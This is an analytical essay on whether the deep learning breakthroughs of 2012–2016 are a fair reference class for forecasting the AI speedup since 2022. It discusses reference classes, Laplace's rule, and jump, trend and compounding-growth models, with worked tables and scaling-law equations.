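# Are the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012–2016 a fair guide to the AI speedup since 2022?

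## The two periods and the argument that links them

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that trains large neural networks on data. Between 2012 and 2016 it brought sudden gains in image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and the board game Go. Since 2022 companies have used the same basic method to build and release general-purpose models that write prose and code, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on their own. Several measures of these models' abilities have begun to rise faster. Both periods are speedups, meaning that some measure of AI progress rises faster than its earlier trend, whatever pattern the rise follows.

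Many people remember 2012–2016 as a burst of progress that soon gave way to regular, predictable improvement. If they are right, and if the period since 2022 resembles that one, the current speedup should give way to similar improvement, but both conditions are open to dispute.

### How networks learn and how researchers score them

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training means finding good values for them. The training program runs the network on an example, such as a photograph of a cat, and measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, makes all those changes together, and moves to the next example. After millions of rounds, errors become much rarer, without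 anyone having written a rule for recognising cats. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations this process uses, accounts for a large part of a modern model's cost.

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a passage of text. The actual next word serves as the correction, so no person has to label the data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes this stage, called pretraining, from a later stage called reinforcement learning. The later stage teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes the steps that earned good grades more likely.

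Researchers measure and compare AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The ImageNet contest, the best-known benchmark of the earlier period, gave every entrant the same photographs and counted the wrong labels. Current benchmarks are quite different. In one test used by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, a model alters a real software project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. The company's other tests include seventy scientific research tasks and a thousand hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge.

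Artificial Analysis combines such results into a composite index that gives each model a single score. When it revised the index in October 2026, it dropped three older tests. It also removed questions from another test because of saturation, which means the best systems score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

### Single-task systems and general-purpose models

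AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, assigned each picture one of a thousand labels. AlphaGo chose moves in Go. Each system did one task, so to build a translator, engineers collected sentences paired with their translations and trained a new network on them. The same general method worked across fields, and engineers reused parts of image networks for other work with images, but making a Go system stronger did not improve translation.

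A general-purpose language model takes in text, and often pictures, and produces text. Because people can express almost any intellectual task in words, one network can translate a letter, correct a program and explain a theorem. Users can switch tasks by changing the instructions, without retraining the model. A better model can therefore raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The Artificial Analysis index tests the same models on office work, coding, science and general ability, and gives the four parts equal weight.

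Reasoning models are general-purpose models trained further with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They write out intermediate steps and start again when they find a mistake. The label is a little loose because it covers several changes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a report from a research group that tracks AI trends, lists three that arrived within the same few months: more computation when answering, heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the written reasoning itself. Because they arrived together, it is hard to credit any one of them with what followed.

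### A short timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, from the University of Toronto, wins the ImageNet contest |
| From about 2012 | Neural networks begin to replace older statistical methods in commercial speech recognition |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol |
| Late 2016 | Google starts to move its translation service to a neural network |
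| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, a chat assistant built on a general-purpose language model |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger general-purpose model |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini |
| 2025–2026 | Agents take on software tasks that occupy a skilled person for hours or days |

AI continued to advance between the two periods. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could handle many text tasks without separate training for each. ChatGPT's release in 2022 more clearly marks when AI reached a mass public than when progress sped up. Epoch AI dates the faster rise in its composite index to September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Its data go back only to 2022, so they cannot show whether progress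 was already faster with ChatGPT and GPT-4 than in the years before.

The agents in the last row are language models that repeatedly issue a command to a computer, read the result and choose the next command until they finish or give up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by time horizon, which is how long a task can take a human before the model's success rate drops below 50%. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at nearly two working days. It was about an hour for an 80% success rate.

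These tasks are also tidy, with a clear test of success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolating from METR's results greatly overstates what models do in ordinary work, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show success only on much shorter tasks. His objection concerns the practical value of the measured gains and leaves open whether their pace has changed.

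### The argument that the speedup will settle

One way to forecast the present speedup is to treat the earlier ones as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster draws a prediction about a new case:

1. Earlier AI speedups usually settled into steady trends.
2. The present speedup is the same kind of event.
3. So the present speedup will probably settle into a steady trend too.

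This is reasoning from experience, and the conclusion is only probable even if both premises are true. It is appealing because a forecaster can look at how earlier episodes turned out without trusting any theory of what drives AI.

If AI progress "settles" into a steady trend, it continues at a constant rate on a stated scale. That rate may be the old one or a new, higher one. After a jump, which is a one-time gain, progress continues at the old rate, whereas with a faster trend the higher rate lasts. The argument as it stands implies only that the rate will stop rising, not that the slower years will return, as a reader might assume from the word "settle".

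The evidence that earlier AI progress was regular is suggestive but rather thin. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) described how the research group AI Impacts searched several dozen technological trends for sudden leaps. The group found that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of previous ImageNet results, which covered a very short span. Progress in computer chess was smooth, but Grace remarked that two AI trends are not many.

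She also noticed that, across the other technologies, sudden leaps tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress, so a leap may signal more fast progress. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, the historical record gives some reason to expect a higher rate after a breakthrough. That expectation is compatible with settling but not with a return to normal.

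Another argument for a slowdown does not depend on history. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributes the recent pace to reinforcement learning, which at first used only a small part of the computing budget. A company can easily multiply a small expense many times over, but once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of all computing, multiplying it further means multiplying the whole budget. The post therefore predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, though it allows that progress could instead accelerate if models become useful enough to speed up research inside the companies that build them.

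### The argument that the old record says little

The opposing argument accepts that past cases can guide forecasts and denies that these ones do:

1. Past cases guide a forecast only if the new case resembles them in whatever made them turn out as they did.
2. The present speedup differs from that of 2012–2016 in generality, investment, research feedback and measurement, and these differences touch the reasons why the earlier gains settled.
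3. So the earlier record says little about whether the present speedup will settle.

This conclusion removes one reason to expect a steady trend, but it doesn't predict runaway progress, and any forecast still needs some other basis. The argument also needs a difference that bears on why the earlier cases turned out as they did. A list of contrasts isn't enough, because any two periods about ten years apart will differ in many ways.

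The most visible difference between the two periods is generality. An advance in a language model can appear in every field where people use it, while advances in Go did not extend to other tasks. It is less certain how general the recent speedup has been. Epoch AI found it on measures weighted towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. AI may have improved more slowly at work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

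Investment is far larger than it was in 2012, which could favour either side of the argument. Heavy spending on chips can drive faster progress than before, but it can also run out. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that further growth at the present pace would cost trillions of dollars after 2030, and expects progress to slow when the growth in spending does.

Research feedback is the use of AI systems to speed up the research that produces better ones. It hardly existed in the earlier period. AlexNet, for example, could not help anyone design its successor. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems as increasingly involved in building their own next versions. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models sooner, the result could be compounding growth, in which the rate of progress keeps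 rising.

METR examined Anthropic's internal data on this point in the autumn of 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's finding that progress there was roughly twice as fast as before, with wide uncertainty, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. This is the most direct evidence that the present case differs in kind, but outsiders can check little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

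Finally, measurement has become less stable. Entrants to the ImageNet contest faced much the same task each year, while companies and evaluators now revise their tests every few months to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Changing the tests can create a false appearance of a speedup or hide a real one, so this difference weakens confidence in both arguments.

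### What depends on the answer

In spring 2026, Todd estimated that if existing trends merely continued, something like artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would arrive in three to four years. An acceleration could shorten that to one or two. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) found that their own forecasting was similarly sensitive to whether the trend in time horizons bends upward. People disagree strongly about whether it does, and the assumption they choose can lead to vastly different predictions.

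Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then changed their forecast dates in response to METR's findings about Anthropic. In November they forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with automated researchers alone than with the best human researchers and no AI.

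One of the forecast's simpler methods extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and it too gave a date before the end of 2027. On these figures, a steady trend at the new rate leaves little more time than compounding growth would. There would be much more time only if progress fell back to the old rate. The forecast relies heavily on METR's report and is subject to the same uncertainty.

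Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions made over the previous eighteen months and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) had all expected less progress than occurred. Only company leaders had mostly expected slightly too much. This is evidence against treating a slowdown as the safe assumption, though it doesn't prove that the next eighteen months will also be fast.

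Preparing for more capable AI systems takes time. Researchers need to learn how to control them, companies need to protect them from theft, and legislatures rarely pass a law in under a year. If progress continued at the old rate, each group could observe one generation of models before the next arrived. METR's pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. In that case, most of the preparation would have to be finished before the acceleration began.

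## When past cases are a fair guide to a new one

A forecaster using a reference class works out what share of its cases had a given outcome, then uses that share, called the base rate, as the chance that the new case will have the same outcome. If four in five comparable railway lines opened late, the forecaster gives the next line an 80% chance of opening late before looking at its plans.

### The case for counting past cases

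In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of past cases. They called a forecast based on the details of a plan the inside view, and said it is usually too optimistic. The outside view is a forecast based only on how similar projects turned out.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made the mistake himself. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school course on judgment and decision-making. After about a year he asked everyone to estimate how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that most had needed seven to ten years and some had given up. The team stuck to its estimate anyway and finished after eight years.

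Experiments on smaller tasks show the same pattern. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. Asked about similar past work, the students correctly said they had finished it one day before the deadline. In another experiment, people who described detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished about three days early, so the detailed planning had made the forecasts worse.

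Planners now use the method for large projects. *The outside view*, an online textbook chapter, gives Edinburgh's tram line and London's Crossrail as examples. In the method's simplest form, planners forecast that a new project will overrun by the average for similar past projects.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, accepts the results about essays and shopping, but thinks they hold because there are many past essays, the same habits produced them all, and the next essay resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. Predicting the next essay is then like drawing one more ball from a barrel after many draws. He doubts that the results carry over to cases where these conditions fail.

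### One event, many reference classes

A seventy-year-old man who runs marathons can be grouped with other seventy-year-olds, with marathon runners or with people in his town. Each group has a different death rate, and it isn't obvious which rate applies to him. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it arises for every major interpretation of probability, including the view that a probability is only a person's degree of belief.

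The reference class problem is less serious for people who make many predictions. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can keep the problem small across a large number of cases but cannot solve it for one individual. The tools can therefore help an insurer with a million customers, but not someone forecasting a single AI speedup.

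Yudkowsky used self-improving AI to illustrate how widely forecasts can differ depending on the class of past cases chosen. The economist Robin Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth, and inferred that the economy would next double every week or two. Another writer had grouped it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true, and dismissed it. Yudkowsky added that he could just as easily choose the origin of life, which would make almost any forecast based on earlier trends far too cautious. Whatever happened, somebody could say afterwards that their class had been the right one. He called this "reference class tennis" and suspected that people often choose the class to fit a conclusion they had already reached.

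The AI speedup since 2022 also belongs to several classes. It is a deep learning breakthrough, an investment boom, and a change in the pace of a technology, like the changes in AI Impacts' survey. These classes may have different base rates.

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) argued that the term "outside view" had made the problem worse. People had stretched it to cover trusting experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and doubting claims because they sound strange. These methods then got credit that reference classes had earned in experiments. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He still liked reference classes, but wanted people to say which method they were using, and suggested "analogy" for arguments from a few loosely similar cases. One reviewer of the post disagreed and found the broad term a helpful reminder to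 step back from the details.

In a 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky held that an outside view requires cases that are close to independent and come from the same distribution, and that no such cases exist for the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, replied that looser comparisons can be useful too, and suggested looking at earlier occasions when someone predicted an event supposedly unlike anything before it. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could learn anything from history about a new technology. But a looser comparison needs more argument that the cases are alike.

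By Yudkowsky's standard, the argument from 2012–2016 is an analogy, because it uses only a handful of cases and because the single-task systems of those years are more like one another than like a general-purpose language model. It may still be a good analogy, but counting cases won't show whether it is.

### Which differences weaken an analogy

A similarity between two cases can make a conclusion less plausible, so an analogy can't be judged by adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which is some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars is colder now than it was 3.5 billion years ago, which makes it more like Antarctica. Yet the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars, because cold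 makes life less likely.

Some British court cases also show which differences matter when applying a past case to a new one. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the contents. A later court applied the same principle to an engineering firm whose careless repair caused a lift to collapse, since the differences between a lift and a bottle of ginger beer had nothing to do with why the manufacturer was liable. The principle did not apply in another case, where a defective crane injured a workman. He had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects, which removed the reason for the original ruling.

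A difference between two cases weakens an analogy only if it affects the cause of the outcome being projected onto the new case. The philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed an early version of this test. In her version, the shared features had to be causally linked to that outcome in the old case, and the new case had to have every essential property of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry treats both conditions as too strict, partly because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. For instance, two-dimensional rectangles and three-dimensional boxes differ in essential ways, yet a mathematician can reasonably use facts about one to guess at facts about the other.

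The philosopher Paul Bartha suggested a more flexible procedure. One first states exactly how the shared features led to the outcome in the old case, then checks whether the new case lacks anything that connection depended on. Bartha calls such a gap a critical disanalogy.

To apply the procedure to AI, a forecaster first needs a reason why the earlier gains settled into a steady pace. Suppose research effort grew slowly and evenly, so each year's work produced roughly as much improvement as the last. AlexNet labelled photographs and today's models write text, but that difference doesn't affect the supposed cause, so it's no reason to change the forecast. Research feedback, in which models help develop better models, does affect the cause, because research effort could then grow as the models improve.

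A different explanation of why progress settled before could change the verdict. Perhaps each field's gains settled because researchers could replace the old methods with neural networks only once. AI's help with research would then matter less, and the main question would be whether the present gains also come from a one-time change. Calling a difference relevant therefore assumes an explanation of why progress settled before, and that explanation needs its own evidence.

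An analogy sometimes leads to a correct prediction even though nobody knows the cause. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity, such as its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metal. He predicted that lightning would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed metal rods. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between this property and the other twelve. However, he was using the analogy to propose an experiment, so it only had to show that the idea was worth testing. Assigning a probability to the course of AI progress requires stronger evidence from past cases.

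### How much five past cases can show

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for turning a run of identical outcomes into a probability. Suppose that every speedup has the same unknown chance *p* of settling into a steady trend, and that a forecaster starts by treating all values of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* speedups have all settled, high values of *p* are more credible than low ones. The forecaster's new estimate is the average of *p*, with each value weighted by *pⁿ*, the probability that it would have produced the observed run:

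∫ *p*ⁿ⁺¹ d*p* ÷ ∫ *p*ⁿ d*p* = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The chance that the next speedup does not settle is the remainder, 1/(*n* + 2). If five earlier speedups all settled, this chance is 1/7, or 14%.

A forecaster who thinks the old cases are only partly relevant can count each one as a fraction of a case. At half weight, five cases count as two and a half, and the chance that the next speedup does not settle rises to 1/4.5, or 22%. At one-fifth weight, they count as one case, and the chance is 1/3, or 33%. If none counts, it is 50%. A moderate discount, such as half weight, therefore still leaves the next speedup more than three times as likely to settle as not.

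The 50% comes from treating every value of *p* as equally likely at the start, so it isn't a finding about AI. Someone could instead start with three equally likely outcomes: progress returns to its old rate, continues at a higher constant rate, or keeps accelerating. The chance of continued acceleration would then start at one in three and be one in eight after five settled cases.

The table shows, for three starting beliefs, the chance that the next speedup does not settle. The starting belief counts as much as two past cases, as in Laplace's rule.

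| Weight given to each of five past cases | Starting chance 20% | Starting chance 50% | Starting chance 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6% | 14% | 23% |
| Half | 9% | 22% | 36% |
| One fifth | 13% | 33% | 53% |
| None | 20% | 50% | 80% |

People who give the old cases full weight reach fairly similar answers, even if they started with very different beliefs. As they give those cases less weight, their answers diverge and depend more on their other beliefs about AI progress.

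The five cases may also count as fewer than five. Laplace's rule treats each case as independent, but the speedups of 2012–2016 had a common cause in deep learning. If something about the method made gains settle in image recognition, it probably had the same effect in speech recognition. Statisticians often approximate the number of independent cases as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the correlation between outcomes. Five cases count as two and a half if the correlation is 0.25, and as one if it is perfect. The chance that the next speedup does not settle is then 22% or 33%, respectively, even if every old case closely resembles the new one.

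A forecaster may need to apply both discounts. Two and a half independent cases at half weight count as 1.25 cases, which gives a chance of about 31%. The old cases are still relevant despite their common cause, because the speedup since 2022 also depends on deep learning. If earlier gains settled because of the method itself, the same may well happen now.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Todd describes a recent case in which forecasters had to decide how much weight to give an older trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate that began in 2024 or return to its earlier rate. Many of Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the two, and they were too low because progress continued at the faster rate.

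Todd's scoring also covers other groups, some of whom missed by more:

| Who made the forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024 | AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
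| Most forecasters | A time horizon of 3 hours, at an 80% success rate, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
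| AI company leaders | Various advances within six months | Mostly within six to eighteen months |

The average expert, superforecaster and member of the public all expected less progress on the programming benchmark than Todd did. The largest errors were in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd, who joined that panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

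Some of these errors came from Todd's misreading of how benchmark scores rise, rather than from expecting a return to the old rate. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. Todd had treated the move from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%. A forecaster who made this mistake could be right that the trend would hold and still predict scores that were much too low.

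Other records are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. After ChatGPT's release, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited an earlier survey in which 352 AI scientists had predicted 32 milestones. It judged their overall picture "just right".

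Some forecasts of AI progress were too fast. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for how AI might develop, described a very rapid rise in AI abilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had helped to write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. But the scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

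Company leaders also look worse on a stricter count. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of five settled predictions as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It grades predictions against their stated dates, whereas Todd gives some credit to those that came true late. The site names no author and covers only a few of the most prominent predictions, so it is weak evidence about leaders in general.

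Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate than those about AI's abilities. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier forecasting contest, similarly found that participants underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount would therefore have made some of them less accurate.

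Simple methods can also do well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in a 2022 tournament failed to beat two basic rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. The result supports extending a trend that has been stable for years, but it is less useful when the trend has just changed and the forecaster has to choose between the old slope and the new one.

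Todd's scores are evidence against using base rates to predict a return to the earlier rate, but not against expecting the new rate to hold. Todd adds that he gave too little weight to further acceleration, so the rate may still be rising.

Like the speedups of 2012–2016, the forecast misses were far from independent, because the same few generations of models raised scores in mathematics and programming and brought in much of the revenue. Someone who now raises every forecast because the recent ones were too low is also relying on a reference class, and it contains only one eighteen-month period.

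## Jumps, faster trends and compounding growth

Todd's forecasts were low because he guessed halfway between an old rate of progress and a new one. Such guesses are hard partly because different kinds of speedup can produce similar numbers for a year or more and then diverge enormously.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its composite Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on this index, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

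### The three patterns in numbers

Suppose an index has been rising by *r* points a year when something changes. Without the change, it would gain *rt* points over the next *t* years.

A jump adds *J* points once, and the old rate, *r*, then continues, so the gain after *t* years is *J* + *rt*. A faster trend replaces *r* with a higher constant rate, *s*, so the gain is *st*. If compounding growth doubles the rate every *d* years, the rate at time *t* is *r* × 2^(*t*/*d*) and the total gain is *rd*(2^(*t*/*d*) − 1) / ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

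The table uses an old rate of 8 points a year, a jump of 8 points, a faster trend of 15 points a year, and a rate that starts at 8 and doubles every year.

| Pattern | Gain after 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Jump | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
| Faster trend | 7.5 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Compounding growth | 4.8 | 11.5 | 35 | 81 | 358 |

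After one year, the jump looks like the biggest speedup and compounding growth looks like the smallest. The faster trend overtakes the jump at about 14 months, and compounding growth overtakes the faster trend at about 20 months, so after three years the order is reversed.

The differences in the first year are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. After a year, the three patterns are only 4.5 points apart. Epoch AI scores o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, at about 137, with a five-point 90% range from 133 to 138.

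A jump matters less for distant milestones. At the old rate, the index would take ten years to gain 80 points. An 8-point jump would cut that to nine years, and it would also bring a milestone 800 points away forward by one year. The faster trend gains 80 points in about five years and four months, and compounding growth does so in three years.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced time horizons, makes the same point about its own forecasts, which are much more sensitive to how fast the time horizon doubles than to its current length. For example, a model with a one-hour time horizon needs a little over seven doublings to reach a month of full-time work, or about 167 hours. At one doubling every seven months, that takes 52 months. Starting from two hours would shorten the wait by seven months, while doubling every four months would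 shorten it by 22.

### Two meanings of "settled"

The word "settled" does not specify the later rate, because a steady trend can follow either a jump or a faster trend. In the example, the two patterns are 13 points apart after three years, and the gap then grows by 7 points a year.

Compounding growth can also become steady. If the rate doubled each year for two years and then stopped rising, it would stay at 32 points a year, four times the old rate, and a historian looking at the following decade would see a steady trend.

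A forecaster who uses earlier speedups as a guide therefore needs to know what rate each one settled at. Even if the old rate returned, the gain from a jump would remain. In the example, the index would stay 8 points above its former path.

### Telling the patterns apart early

One simple test is to compare recent gains with slightly older ones, because the total gain over the year doesn't show whether progress slowed, held steady or sped up. In the example, the jump gives 12 points in the first six months and 4 in the next six. The faster trend gives 7.5 points in each half-year, while compounding growth gives 4.8 and then 6.8.

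Companies release models at irregular intervals, and one strong release can distort the comparison. AI Impacts therefore generally starts a new trend only after two leaps in a row, as its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains. This guards against false alarms but delays recognition of a real change.

Todd faced this problem in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, seemed to represent six months of progress in only two. He considered four explanations:

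- The result was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up with its rivals.
- Anthropic had increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which it could not keep repeating.
- Models were learning general skills for long tasks, which would make progress on those tasks keep accelerating.
- AI was already making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

A fluke would leave the old trend in place, and a one-time increase in compute would produce a jump. The other two explanations could lead to compounding growth. Todd thought the first two were the most plausible but could not rule out any of the four with evidence from only one model.

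More data help but may not settle the question. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, the best fit was one straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest. The reasoning models had both a jump and a trend two to three times as fast.

In a mixture like this, the gain is *J* + *st*. With the numbers from the table, it is 23 points after one year and 53 after three. Extending the first year's gain in a straight line would give 69 points after three years, because it would count the jump as part of the trend.

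Several accelerating curves also predicted the results well, so Epoch AI could not pin down a precise growth rate. The choice among them matters a great deal over a few years. Take three curves on which the rate starts at 8 points a year and reaches 16 after one year:

| How the rate rises | Gain after 1 year | Gain after 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| By 8 points a year, every year | 12 | 60 |
| By doubling every year | 11.5 | 81 |
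| Along a hyperbola, with each doubling taking less time than the last | 11.3 | 198 |

They differ by less than one point after a year. The hyperbola reaches infinity after about 3.4 years, so it must stop fitting any real index before then. A time horizon is an exception. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* notes that it could in principle become infinite, because a model might complete tasks of any length, though such a model would still have limits on what it could do.

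### Why steady trends arise

In many areas of deep learning, error falls as a power of compute. Multiplying compute by ten cuts the error by the same fraction each time, whether the starting point is a small network or a large one. If *E* is the error, *C* is training compute, and *a* and *b* are constants, then *E* = *aC*^(−*b*). Suppose also that compute grows exponentially, so that *C* = *C*₀e^(*gt*), where *C*₀ is the starting amount and *g* is the growth rate. Taking logarithms gives a steady trend in two lines:

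ln *E* = ln *a* − *b* ln *C*

ln *E* = (ln *a* − *b* ln *C*₀) − *bgt*

Everything in the brackets is constant, so the logarithm of the error falls by *bg* every year. Each further reduction in error takes far more compute than the last, but progress stays steady because researchers increase compute fast enough to keep up.

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020) examined 1,058 research papers and compared the error rates of image recognition systems with the computing hardware used to train them. They estimate that *b* in the equation above is about 1/14 for ImageNet, which means that halving the error takes about 16,000 times as much compute. Between 2012 and 2019, the compute used by leading AI systems grew roughly tenfold a year.

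At those rates, error would fall by about 15% a year. The next table shows how an initial error of 40% would change over five years under different paths for compute.

| Compute over the next five years | Error after five years | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Grows tenfold a year, as before | 18% | Old trend continues |
| Gets one extra tenfold increase, then grows tenfold a year | 15% | Jump |
| Grows a hundredfold a year | 8% | Faster trend |
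| Grows tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold, and so on | 3% | Compounding growth |
| Grows threefold a year | 27% | Slower trend |
| Stops growing | 40% | No progress |

On a logarithmic scale, raising growth from tenfold to hundredfold doubles the rate of progress. If growth stopped, researchers could still train a network as large as the latest one every year, but the error would stay the same.

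The real data are much less tidy than the table. Compute explained less than half of the variation in ImageNet results on one of the paper's measures, and some other fields needed far more compute for the same improvement. For object detection, translation and one other language task, *b* was closer to 1/50, so increasing compute tenfold each year would cut the error by only about 4% or 5% a year. Some of the data also fitted a different curve, in which error falls by a fixed amount, rather than a fixed fraction, each time compute is multiplied by a given factor.

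Chess and Go programs showed steady progress of that second kind. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, measured it with Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points in chess and 246 in Go. From 1957 to 2019, the computing power used by chess programs grew by 38% a year, which would account for about 34 points a year at that rate. Their ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Weather forecasts also improved in this way, with each tenfold increase in computing power making three-day temperature forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate.

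Steady progress in these fields reflects decades of exponential growth in computing power. The pace of progress should change when that growth does, so its steadiness does not show that some law fixes it.

### What better methods do to the trend

Researchers also improve their methods, and a better network design can lower error without more data or compute. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested how such improvements affect the trend. They took leading systems for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained versions of each on larger and larger portions of the same data. In all four fields, error fell as a power of the amount of data.

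When they compared different designs within a field, one was often better than another, but both improved at the same relative rate as the data grew. On a logarithmic plot of error against data, a better design moved the line down without making it steeper, and the team found nothing that changed the slope. Two quite different speech recognition systems, for instance, had almost identical slopes.

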